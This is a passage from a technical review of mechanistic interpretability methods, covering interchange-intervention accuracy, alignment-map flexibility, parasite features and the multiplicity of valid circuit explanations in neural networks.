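Grant and colleagues tested two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which read one token at a time and carry all information from earlier tokens in a single list of numbers. Each network had at least 99 percent accuracy on the task. One version of the task used different tokens for items and responses, and another used the same token for both. A swap counted as a success only if the network got every remaining response and the stopping point right. The scores below use rotations as alignment maps.

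| Network and task version | Up-down: count | Up-down: phase | Up-up: items | Up-up: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different tokens | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LSTM, different tokens | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GRU, same token | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| LSTM, same token | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

With different tokens, the up-down program scores clearly higher. The up-up program still scores around 0.5, but much of that probably comes from swaps between two moments when items are still arriving. Both programs have the same count at those moments, so these swaps can't distinguish them, and the scores don't mean that up-up is half right. A plot of the GRU's state in its two main directions of variation also supports up-down. The state moves along a line as items arrive, jumps sideways at the signal, and moves back along a parallel line during the responses.

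When items and responses were the same token, neither program fit the GRU. This may be because, as the plot showed, the state jumped back to the start of a parallel line at the signal and then moved forward again at a speed that depended on the number of items. Grant and colleagues wrote a new program to match this behavior, which always counts up to the same total but takes larger steps when there are fewer items. It scored only 0.58, so it is still unclear what this network does. A more flexible alignment map raised the scores of both original programs above 0.9, but the scores then no longer distinguished between them.

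The two-layer transformers in the same study needed a different explanation. Each layer of a transformer works from the results of the layer below, so adding one to a running count takes a new layer for every item, and two layers can't do that for 20 items. As expected, the up-down count scored only 0.13. A third program gives each item a value of +1 and each response −1, and adds up the whole sequence again at every step instead of keeping a running count. It scored 0.80, and 0.94 after Grant and colleagues inserted blank tokens so that the networks couldn't use position as a substitute for counting.

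The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because the swaps took place at the network's input layer, where copying a token's value is close to replacing the token. A simpler experiment rules out a running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire state at the current token, after the first layer, with the state from another sequence, and the network's behavior was unchanged 96 percent of the time. The swap would have transferred any running count in that state, whether or not a search could have found it.

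### Two ways of tracking rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, compared four algorithms without using interchange accuracy. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to read up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the resulting order after each one. For each candidate, they worked out in advance what several kinds of experiment should show:

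- A step-by-step algorithm applies one more rearrangement at each layer.
- An all-at-once algorithm finds the result within a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is.
- A pairwise algorithm (the paper calls it "associative") combines neighboring rearrangements, then pairs of pairs, so the stretch it covers doubles at each layer. It needs about seven layers for 100 rearrangements.
- A parity-first algorithm works out early whether the result takes an odd or even number of two-object exchanges, which rules out half of the possible orders. It finds the rest in a pairwise way.

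The main experiment changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for all tokens up to a certain point. If this brought back the original answer, the network was still using information from those tokens at that layer. Some of the trained networks showed the pairwise pattern and others the parity-first pattern. Li and colleagues found no evidence for the step-by-step or all-at-once algorithms. A 12-layer Pythia model has too few layers to apply 100 rearrangements at one per layer.

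The clearest evidence came from splitting the pairs by whether the original and changed sequences had the same parity. For pairs with the same parity, the pairwise and parity-first algorithms predict the same doubling pattern, and both groups of networks showed it. The predictions differ only for pairs with different parity. On those pairs, the pairwise networks still showed doubling, while the parity-first networks settled the parity all at once, around layers 3 to 5.

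Other evidence led to the same grouping. In the parity-first networks, a simple classifier could read the parity from early layers, and the networks got the parity right even on sequences too long for them to solve fully. They also had attention heads (components that draw information from earlier tokens) that favored odd rearrangements. For the strongest such head, this preference was significant at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested with three objects and 84 percent with five. In the pairwise networks, no head exceeded 6 percent.

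Li and colleagues call these patterns necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm, and they do not explain how a parity-first network combines the information that parity doesn't provide. The parity-first candidate is therefore less specific than the pairwise one and easier for a network to match. But the distinction allows predictions about training. Networks that first learned to predict only parity later became parity-first, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become pairwise. In some cases, two networks learned different algorithms when only the order of their training data differed. A result for one network may therefore not apply to another with the same design and task.

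A follow-up, *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), repeated the three-object training with four Pythia models. One became parity-first and three became pairwise. In a separate experiment with five objects, none of the 36 smaller transformers became pairwise.

Zhang and Li also found that parity is only one of several groupings a network can track. Four objects have 24 possible orders, which parity divides into two groups of 12, but they can also be divided more finely into six groups of four. One transformer picked the right group of four almost every time for the first 20 rearrangements. When it had the right group, it picked the right order within it only 25 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The group of four also determines the parity, so this network could pass a test for parity tracking although it tracks something more detailed. With three or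 five objects, parity is the only such grouping that a pairwise algorithm could use, so the original list of candidates omitted none in those cases.

The results may not carry over to ordinary language either. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained models reading about objects being put into, moved between and removed from numbered boxes. The models seemed to gather the relevant objects all at once, at the end of the question. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the sentences name each object, so the models can look objects up without following every change.

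## Control experiments on how easily a high score arises

A high interchange accuracy can come from the network or from the search that aligned the candidate algorithm with it. In the Alpaca study, the search scored up to 0.69 on a network with random weights, and in the counting study, a more flexible alignment map raised the scores of two conflicting programs above 0.9. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every candidate algorithm fits every network perfectly.

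### A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps

The theorem replaces the rotation in DAS with an arbitrary reversible function. (It has to be reversible because the researcher must turn the altered coordinates back into activations before the network can continue.) The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
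- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- The network is wide and deep enough for each of the candidate's variables to have its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

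Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove that, ignoring rounding errors, a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second. The third can fail in theory, because some language models have tokens they can never output, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It first gives new coordinates to every state that an input can produce, each of which identifies the whole state on its own. This is possible because there are only countably many states, while a coordinate can be any real number. Each coordinate then contains complete information about the input, including the value of any variable the candidate would compute from it.

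When a researcher copies one coordinate from the source into the base, the copied coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, so together they determine which answer the candidate predicts. No ordinary input produces this mixture of coordinates, so the map can translate it into any unused activations. In the proof, the map translates it into activations that make the network give the predicted answer. Unused ones always remain, because each answer has uncountably many activations and there are only countably many mixtures.

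For the swap from (7,5,4) into (1,2,3) in the addition task, one map could produce activations that lead to 15, as "X and Y first" predicts, and another could produce activations that lead to 10, as "Y and Z first" predicts. Both candidates would get perfect scores on the same network. Each map would in effect be a lookup table of one candidate's predictions, and Sutter and colleagues accept that this is an extreme form of overfitting.

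A map can create a step that the network lacks even without a lookup table. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that compare two pairs of binary digits and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The first circuit stores whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the results. The second stores the final answer and whether the left pair matches. A reversible function converts the second circuit into the first, because the right pair matches exactly when the left result equals the final answer.

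Suppose a network works like the second circuit. In the base, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is false. Conversion turns this state into "left true, right false". Copying "left false" from a source changes it to "left false, right false", and converting back gives the answer "true". The first circuit predicts the same answer, so it passes the test, although the network never stored a result for the right pair and the conversion computed and inserted the new answer.

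A linear map can't do this if the network stores only those two values. Changing the left result from true to false has to raise the stored answer when the right pair doesn't match and lower it when the right pair does. But if each source has the same answer as its base, a linear swap shifts the stored answer by the same amount in both cases.

Geiger and colleagues connect this to an old problem in philosophy. On early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's steps. Critics replied that such mappings are far too easy to find, and many philosophers concluded that a definition must also restrict which mappings count.

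### What the search finds in untrained networks

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a search would find it from a limited number of examples. So Sutter and colleagues also ran searches with three classes of map. The simplest swapped individual neurons, the second was linear, as in ordinary DAS, and the third was a reversible neural network of adjustable size. They measured all the main scores on pairs that the search had not used.

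The first task was a version of the matching-pairs problem, with objects made of four numbers each and a small network with three hidden layers. With linear maps, the candidate that stores both match results and the one that stores only the left result scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two. With the non-linear map, both scores were close to perfect in every layer, so they no longer showed where the network held these results. The most flexible maps also scored above 0.8 on networks with random weights.

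One candidate, which stores the first object itself, scored about 0.5 with every class of map, including the non-linear one. This is no better than guessing. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1.28 million pairs, it never scored above 0.55, even on those pairs. When they used only 1,000 pairs, it scored above 0.99 on them. A map of a given size can therefore memorize a small training set but not a large one, so training on more pairs gives some practical protection against misleadingly high scores that the theorem doesn't.

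The second task was completing sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The candidate algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. The non-linear map fit the candidate perfectly to all four models when their weights were still random. After training, it also fit the candidate, less accurately, to the two smaller models, even though they can't do the task.

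In the largest model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. A large non-linear map scored close to 1 throughout, including during about the first 3,000 steps, before the model had begun to learn the task.

A model that can't do a task isn't using the candidate algorithm to do it. But an untrained network still preserves information about the sentence, and a flexible map can learn to solve the task from that information. Linear maps may also do this to a small extent, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. The same may have happened with Alpaca, whose score for the left-boundary algorithm was higher than its task accuracy.

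### Networks that were taught one of two algorithms

The most useful experiment for choosing between candidate algorithms used networks whose algorithm was known. Let A, B and C each record whether a pair of objects matches. The task is to answer true if A and B are both true or B and C are both true, which is equivalent to requiring B and at least one of A and C. One candidate stores "A and B" and "B and C", while its rival stores "B" and "A or C".

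Sutter and colleagues trained some networks so that swapping certain second-layer neurons had the effects the first candidate predicts, and trained others so that swapping them had the effects the rival predicts. They then froze the networks and searched for alignments with both candidates. The table shows the second-layer scores.

| What the network learned to store | Alignment map | Score for "A and B", "B and C" | Score for "B", "A or C" |
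|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | Linear | 1.00 | About 0.75 |
| "A and B", "B and C" | Non-linear | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| "B", "A or C" | Linear | About 0.65 | 1.00 |
| "B", "A or C" | Non-linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right candidate both times, but non-linear maps couldn't distinguish the two. The scores of 0.65 and 0.75 are also a useful baseline, because they show how high a candidate can score when the network learned its rival. Half of the swaps were supposed to change the answer, so swaps with no effect would have scored 0.5.

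Those middling scores may not be entirely spurious. The training ensured that the network stored one candidate's variables, but it didn't prevent the network from storing others. The two sets of variables also overlap; for example, B must be true whenever "A and B" is true.

### How a linear map can join two unrelated directions

Linear maps can also produce steps that a network doesn't use, although this experiment makes them look safe. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an English language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding one neuron, which is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. A researcher then tests an absurd candidate algorithm, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects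 take "are".

An example with invented numbers shows how the candidate can seem to work. Suppose another direction in the same layer controls the verb. Its value is −1 for singular subjects, and the model outputs "are" if the value goes above 0. "The man next to the counter" then has gender −1 and number −1, and "The woman next to the counter" has gender +1 and number −1.

The researcher chooses a linear map under which a swap adds the difference in gender between source and base to both the gender and number coordinates. Swapping from the woman sentence into the man sentence adds 2 to each, so the number coordinate goes from −1 to +1 and the model outputs "are". Swapping between two masculine subjects adds nothing, so the model still outputs "is". Gender now appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect on anything.

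In general, swapping one coordinate of a linear map changes the base's activations $h_b$ to

$$h_b+\langle r,\;h_s-h_b\rangle\,w$$

Here $h_s$ is the source's activations. The swap measures the difference between source and base along the direction r, and moves the base by that amount along w. In the example, r is the gender direction, and w is the sum of the gender and number directions. Sutter and colleagues call a direction that separates the inputs "discriminative" and one that controls the output "steering". If an alignment map joins a discriminative direction to a causally unrelated steering direction, the result is a parasite feature.

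The map can also multiply the difference by a factor λ before adding it along the steering direction. This factor has to be large enough for swaps between the two groups to change the output, and small enough for swaps within a group to leave it alone. When the two directions are perpendicular, the condition is

$$\frac{\text{longest distance to cover}}{\text{smallest difference between groups}}<\lambda<\frac{\text{smallest distance to the boundary}}{\text{largest difference within a group}}$$

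The distances are along the steering direction and the differences are along the discriminative one. The paper proves that if each group is compact and the groups are far enough apart, a suitable λ exists and the false candidate can pass every swap. The proof assumes that the network already gives the candidate's answers when there is no swap between groups. That isn't true of the gender example, where the model still outputs "is" after a swap between two feminine subjects.

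Rotations are more restricted, because r and w must be the same direction. In the example, a rotation that blends gender and number equally would add only 1 to the number coordinate, leaving it at 0, on the boundary. The paper proves that rotations can also produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions, including a larger gap between the groups.

### Subject gender and the carried one

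In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These rotate the activations, apply another linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swap one of the two. They trained these maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make a subject's gender control the verb, and tested them on 50 other pairs. Because a sentence can have many grammatical continuations, they measured how much a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form relative to the original one.

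The maps had strong effects in Pythia-1B, and did so more consistently than plain rotations. At the best layer in Qwen2-1.5B, swaps using the maps multiplied the odds by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the factor was about 12 with either kind of map, so a plain rotation may be enough to find a parasite feature there. The true candidate had a stronger effect than the false one: aligning the subject's actual number in Pythia-1B multiplied the odds by about 74. But a researcher who tested only the false candidate could easily have taken it for a success.

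The second experiment is more worrying because its candidate is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. The *MIB* benchmark had suggested that a language model adding two-digit numbers might store whether the ones digits produce a carry. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which has a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99 percent of such sums right, but *MIB* found no rotation that aligned it with this variable. The swaps worked well with the slightly more flexible map, and best in layer 20.

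Sutter and colleagues then repeated the search in that layer with deliberately false candidates, in which the carry changes the sum by some number other than 10. If the number is 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change 91 to 88. They tried every number from 1 to 9, and each candidate scored at least 96.6 percent. Since the search succeeds so easily with false candidates, its success with 10 is hardly any evidence that the model stores a carry there.

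They also moved activations to points across the plane of the two adjusted coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In the carry task, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the output changed along the other. With actual number agreement, singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

Finally, they removed the plane from the activations. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1 on average. If the model stored the carry only in that plane, removing it should have caused errors in many of the sums with a carry, which are nearly half of all sums. Sutter and colleagues caution that models can compensate for missing components, so this result isn't conclusive. The experiments also don't refute the carry algorithm, because the model could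 represent the carry in a non-linear way.

The argument depends on the two directions being causally unrelated, which the paper defines only informally. It is easy to accept that gender and verb number are unrelated, but a carry and a change of 10 are closely related in arithmetic, so the case against that alignment rests mainly on the false candidates and the removal test. The paper doesn't test a way of preventing parasite features, but these checks can help detect them.

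### The earlier dispute over illusory subspaces

The idea of parasite features grew out of a 2023 argument by Makelov, Lange and colleagues. They described swaps along a blend of two directions. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is "dormant", meaning that it affects the output but doesn't normally vary. Such a swap changes the network's answer to match a candidate algorithm's prediction. They called this an interpretability illusion because the swap relies on the first direction, which the rest of the network doesn't use.

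Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that relying on such a direction isn't a fault in itself. For example, a network might store a value in two neurons even though the next layer uses only one of them. That layer then ignores part of the direction that represents the value, but the value is real and the network uses it.

Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions as a special case of parasite features. In their version, neither direction has to be ignored or dormant. The network may use both for different purposes, as it could with gender and number. The reply by Wu and colleagues therefore doesn't settle the problem, because the objection is now that the map joins two things the network keeps separate. The example in that reply does show that ignored directions alone are not enough reason to reject an alignment.

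### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

One response is to allow only simple maps. This worked in the networks that had learned one of two known algorithms, and it rules out lookup tables. But it can make a true candidate fail, because networks don't always represent things linearly. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged along a helix. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear representation. The paper leans towards trusting the linear map in the names task, because the map's score followed the model's performance, but it acknowledges that it can't formally justify this.

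A second response is to require the alignment to work on new inputs. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier perfect scores on the untrained model had therefore probably depended on memorizing names.

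Testing on new words is not enough to detect a parasite feature, however. In an experiment in *Parasite Features*, Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The false candidate labels entertainment positive and food negative, whatever the adjectives. The training and test sentences shared no nouns or adjectives, yet on the test sentences, swaps between the two topics still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map had found a direction that separates food from entertainment in general, so it also worked for words that were not used in the search.

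Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalization and prediction are the best setting for studying these questions. One approach is to predict what the network does on unfamiliar inputs without any swap. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly in tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model's internal states carry the key variables of a known mechanism, and the other predicts correctness from the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to cause and effect.

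This is a different kind of test because its target is the network's own behavior, including its mistakes, which a search can't produce by inserting an answer. It could also help choose between candidates. If Llama stores a carry in a certain place, the stored value should tend to be wrong when the model's sum is off by 10. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a parasite feature.

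### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two candidates' scores are comparable only if the researcher used the same class of map for both. The carry algorithm fails with rotations and succeeds with a slightly larger class, so a difference between its score with the larger class and a rival's score with rotations would reflect the maps more than the algorithms. It is better to report every candidate's score with each class of map, which also shows when the scores stop distinguishing between the candidates.

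The search effort has to be equal too, including the number of layers, subspace sizes and random restarts. Small differences can decide whether a search succeeds. In one run of about 7,800 steps on an untrained Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues saw no progress between about steps 4,000 and 6,000, followed by a sudden improvement. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the candidate didn't fit. In another case, they found no good alignment for a trained model that could do the task, and suspected that they hadn't tuned the search enough.

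All candidates also need the same test data, with names, numbers or wording that the search hasn't used. The comparison should include at least one deliberately false candidate as a control. A network with random weights is a useful control for maps that solve the task themselves, but it may not reveal parasite features, which need steering directions that perhaps only a trained network has. The false candidate should have as many variables and possible values as the real ones, and should predict a changed answer about as often. Otherwise its score could differ because chance matches are more or less common.

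In the addition task, a control for "X and Y first" could use the same variable, P = X+Y, but predict an answer one lower whenever a swap changes P. The control would still give the right sum on every ordinary input, but for the base (1,2,3) and the source (7,5,4) it would predict 14 instead of 15. If the search can find a subspace that produces 14 about as reliably as another produces 15, the score for "X and Y first" is not evidence that the network adds X and Y first.

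## Exhaustive searches that find many algorithms fitting equally well

Control experiments can expose a candidate algorithm that scores well only because the search was flexible, but several candidates may remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts how many fit, using networks so small that a computer can check every possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained these networks on logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Because they checked every explanation, the results don't depend on how well anyone tuned a search.

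### Circuit first or algorithm first

Researchers look for explanations in two orders, and the study tested both. In the circuit-first order ("where-then-what"), they start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task when the rest is switched off. A circuit is perfect if it gives the right answer on every input. They then interpret the circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agrees with the neuron's activations.

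The algorithm-first order ("what-then-where") starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for an alignment, as DAS does. A perfect fit means an interchange accuracy of 1. The search considered only groups of whole neurons as locations for a variable, because it is impossible to list every rotation. These results therefore don't involve the flexible maps that can make any candidate fit. An alignment is minimal if it contains no unnecessary neurons. Without that condition, adding idle neurons to a good alignment would produce many more alignments.

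### One XOR network

In the main XOR example, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. In the algorithm-first search, both candidate algorithms tested had perfect alignments, with a total of 159 minimal ones.

A single neuron helps explain why there are so many interpretations. XOR has four possible inputs, and the neuron may have a different activation for each. To treat the neuron as true or false, a researcher has to choose one of three places to put a cutoff between the four values, then decide which side counts as true. That gives up to six gates for one neuron, and the choices multiply across neurons, although many combinations won't fit together. Some interpretations differ only in naming. A neuron labeled "A and B" could also be labeled "not both", as long as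 the next gate changes to match.

For a second XOR network, the study tested a longer list of 56 formulas. The swaps eliminated 52 of them, but the other four fit perfectly. The network also had 59 perfect circuits.

The median number of explanations rose with network size, from 8 in the smallest networks tested to 3,700 in the largest with the algorithm-first search, and from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal alignment.

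Méloux and colleagues also varied the training, but multiple explanations remained a problem. They trained some networks on several logic functions at once, which might be expected to leave less room for alternative explanations. In other experiments, they changed how low the error had to be before training stopped, or added noise. In a network that classified handwritten digits, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

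### Different algorithms or different locations

These totals combine cases where different algorithms fit the same network with cases where one algorithm fits in several places. Only the first kind leaves a researcher unsure which steps the network takes. In the main XOR example, the 159 alignments belong to two algorithms, an average of about 80 locations each. The study also counted the two kinds separately and found an average of 2.70 algorithms per network and 2.84 locations per algorithm.

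The number of alignments probably grows with network size mostly because a bigger network has more locations, or groups of neurons, to try. The number of ways to write XOR stays the same. With a list of 56 formulas, 3,700 alignments would mean an average of at least 66 locations per fitting formula, even if every formula fit.

Two different algorithms can fit a network equally well and both be right. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "only A, or only B". The table describes an invented network that computes XOR both ways, one after the other.

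| Inputs A, B | Layer 1: A or B | Layer 1: A and B | Layer 1: A | Layer 2: only A | Layer 2: only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In layer 2, "only A" is on when the first and third neurons of layer 1 are on and the second is off. "Only B" is on when the first is on and the other two are off. The output is therefore "A or B, but not both" for whatever values a swap gives the first two neurons, so the first algorithm passes every test in layer 1. The second passes every test in layer 2. Both algorithms are correct, and a fuller description of the network would include them as successive stages.

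The two algorithms couldn't both pass in separate neurons of the same layer. Suppose one layer held all four variables in four neurons. Under the first algorithm, if the inputs are (0,0) and we switch "A or B" on, the output should be 1. Under the second, if the inputs are (1,0) and we switch "only A" off, the output should be 0. But both swaps leave the four neurons in the same state, and the network can't produce two different outputs from one state. So it matters where the tied algorithms fit, which a count of perfect alignments doesn't show.

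### What toy networks can show

The enumeration proves that perfect interchange accuracy doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, even when the researcher has tried every swap. It can't show how common such ties are in large language models, where they could be rarer or more common. XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only 16 ordered pairs of inputs, four of which pair an input with itself, and each remaining swap gives a yes-or-no result. The addition task has far more pairs and possible answers, which should eliminate many more wrong algorithms. But a language model also has vastly more places where an algorithm could fit.

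Later studies of pretrained models have found many cases where different locations fit equally well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the names task, which is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Their method penalizes a new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both got every sentence right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections across the two circuits. Over 20 runs, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, and only 20 did when the penalty was removed.

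Chen and colleagues think that such circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active while the model runs normally. Their own theory also allows a more modest interpretation. It treats the model's output as a sum of contributions from many connections, and there are so many possible subsets of these connections that some are bound to have nearly the same sum. The search also uses optimization to select roughly 1,000 of 32,500 connections and sets the rest to zero, so it may assemble a working combination that the intact model doesn't rely on.

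*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested language models with one to two billion parameters on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from a question about the first step only. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("France") to the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

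These ties seem to be more common when the model's preference for the right answer is weak. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases with a weak preference, but in only 4 of the 13 with a strong one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so this is only suggestive. But it fits another result, that the neurons' effects were mostly additive. If a small total effect is enough to change an answer, many groups of neurons can produce it, and their success is only weak evidence about which algorithm the model uses.

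*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different circuits do different things. The team extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using words that were rare or common in the training data. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly using words of similar frequency. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare-word and common-word inputs also worked.

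To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Switching off components confirmed that six of the networks used different parts for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. Their failure to find a difference among the 75 circuits is therefore more convincing, and at least on the copying task, those circuits look like many samples of one mechanism.

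That conclusion doesn't always hold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers have to make in this kind of analysis, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who finds two circuits can't assume that they carry out the same algorithm or that they carry out different ones. Testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the other is a reasonable way to check.

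### Ties at lower scores

Ties at a perfect score make ties at 0.7 more of a problem, because any algorithm that scores 1 also passes a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold can only add candidates. If four of 56 formulas pass when a single failed swap disqualifies a formula, at least four will pass when 30 percent of swaps may fail.

A tie at 0.7 is also weaker evidence than a tie at 1 that the candidates are similar. If two candidates share an alignment and both score 1, they agree on every tested pair, but if both score 0.7, they may disagree on up to 60 percent of the pairs. In a test of ten swaps, a candidate can score 0.7 in 120 ways, depending on which seven swaps it gets right, but it can score 1 in only one way.

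A partial tie is easier to break in one respect, though, because the researcher can compare where the candidates fail. If two candidates each score 0.7, and one fails mostly on large numbers while the other fails mostly on small ones, the researcher learns something about the network from that difference. Two perfect candidates have no failures to compare, and once every pair has been tried, more swaps of the same kind can't separate them.

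### Choosing the smallest explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* argues that preferring the explanation with the fewest neurons or connections isn't enough to break a tie. The 159 alignments for XOR were already minimal, with nothing left to remove. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for using few neurons, so there is no particular reason why the smallest circuit should matter most.

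The results from GPT-2 support this. The two circuits that solved every sentence differed in size by only 131 connections, so it would be arbitrary to call the smaller one the real mechanism. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three connections, but it got only 86.7 percent of the sentences right. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent.

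When Chen and colleagues removed all three connections from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 percent. A new search that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80 percent on the whole task. But when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found sparse circuits that worked well without the three connections. So whether a component looks essential can depend on which inputs the researcher counts as one task.

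### Whether one explanation is needed

Ties may not matter to researchers who take a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to predict what the network will do and let people control it. Several explanations can do that equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* says that uniqueness may be unnecessary for prediction and control, but describes its absence as a problem if the aim is to understand the network. It also discusses stricter criteria and requiring several kinds of evidence at once.

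The pragmatic view works well for someone who wants to change an answer by a swap, since any of the tied alignments will do. It is less useful for removing an ability, which requires knowing about the alternatives. Cutting one connection that GPT-2 uses for the names task has almost no effect, because other connections still support the task. Predictions also may not hold as well on new inputs. In the experiments by Yavuz, overwriting a group of neurons had similar effects when the question was rephrased, but much weaker effects on other two-step questions. Two explanations that tie on the tested inputs may make different predictions on new ones, and then even a pragmatist has to choose between them.

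### When two explanations count as the same

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose comparing the networks that each explanation fits. They call a network an implementation of an algorithm if the algorithm faithfully describes the network under some permitted alignment. Two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

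Under this rule, "A and B" and "not both" count as the same label for a neuron if the rest of the algorithm changes to match, because every network that fits one version fits the other. "A or B, but not both" and "only A, or only B" are different explanations, even though they fit the network in the table equally well. For example, the first fits a network with just two hidden neurons, one for "A or B" and one for "A and B", but the second doesn't. Those neurons have the same values for the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), so they can't hold "only A", which is true for (1,0) and false for (0,1).

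In these terms, two algorithms tie when one network belongs to both sets of implementations, and they are equivalent when the sets are identical. Nested candidates fall in between, because one set contains the other. For example, every network that adds X and Y and then Z also implements the trivial algorithm, but not every network that implements the trivial algorithm adds in that order. Equivalence also depends on which alignments are permitted, and if any reversible map is allowed, nearly all explanations become equivalent.

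Exact equality is too strict for real networks, so Sun and Toneva measure the distance between the two sets. They take the implementation in either set that is furthest from anything in the other set, and use its distance to the nearest member of that other set. Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, but their main results relate this distance to something measurable, which is how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. Under their assumptions,

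$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-e}{L+1}\;\le\; d_{\text{interp}}\;\le\; d_{\text{repr}}+e+2\omega+\kappa_1+\kappa_2$$

Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the explanations and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the error of the linear map. e allows for differences between the networks' outputs and for imperfect summaries of their activations, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a network from a summary. L measures how sharply a summary can change when the network's internal states change slightly. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same explanation.

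The left side means that two networks with very different activations must have different explanations, unless e or L is large. The right side means that similar activations imply similar explanations, but only if κ is small. A vague explanation has very different implementations and therefore a large κ. For the trivial algorithm, κ is at its maximum, so the upper limit is useless.

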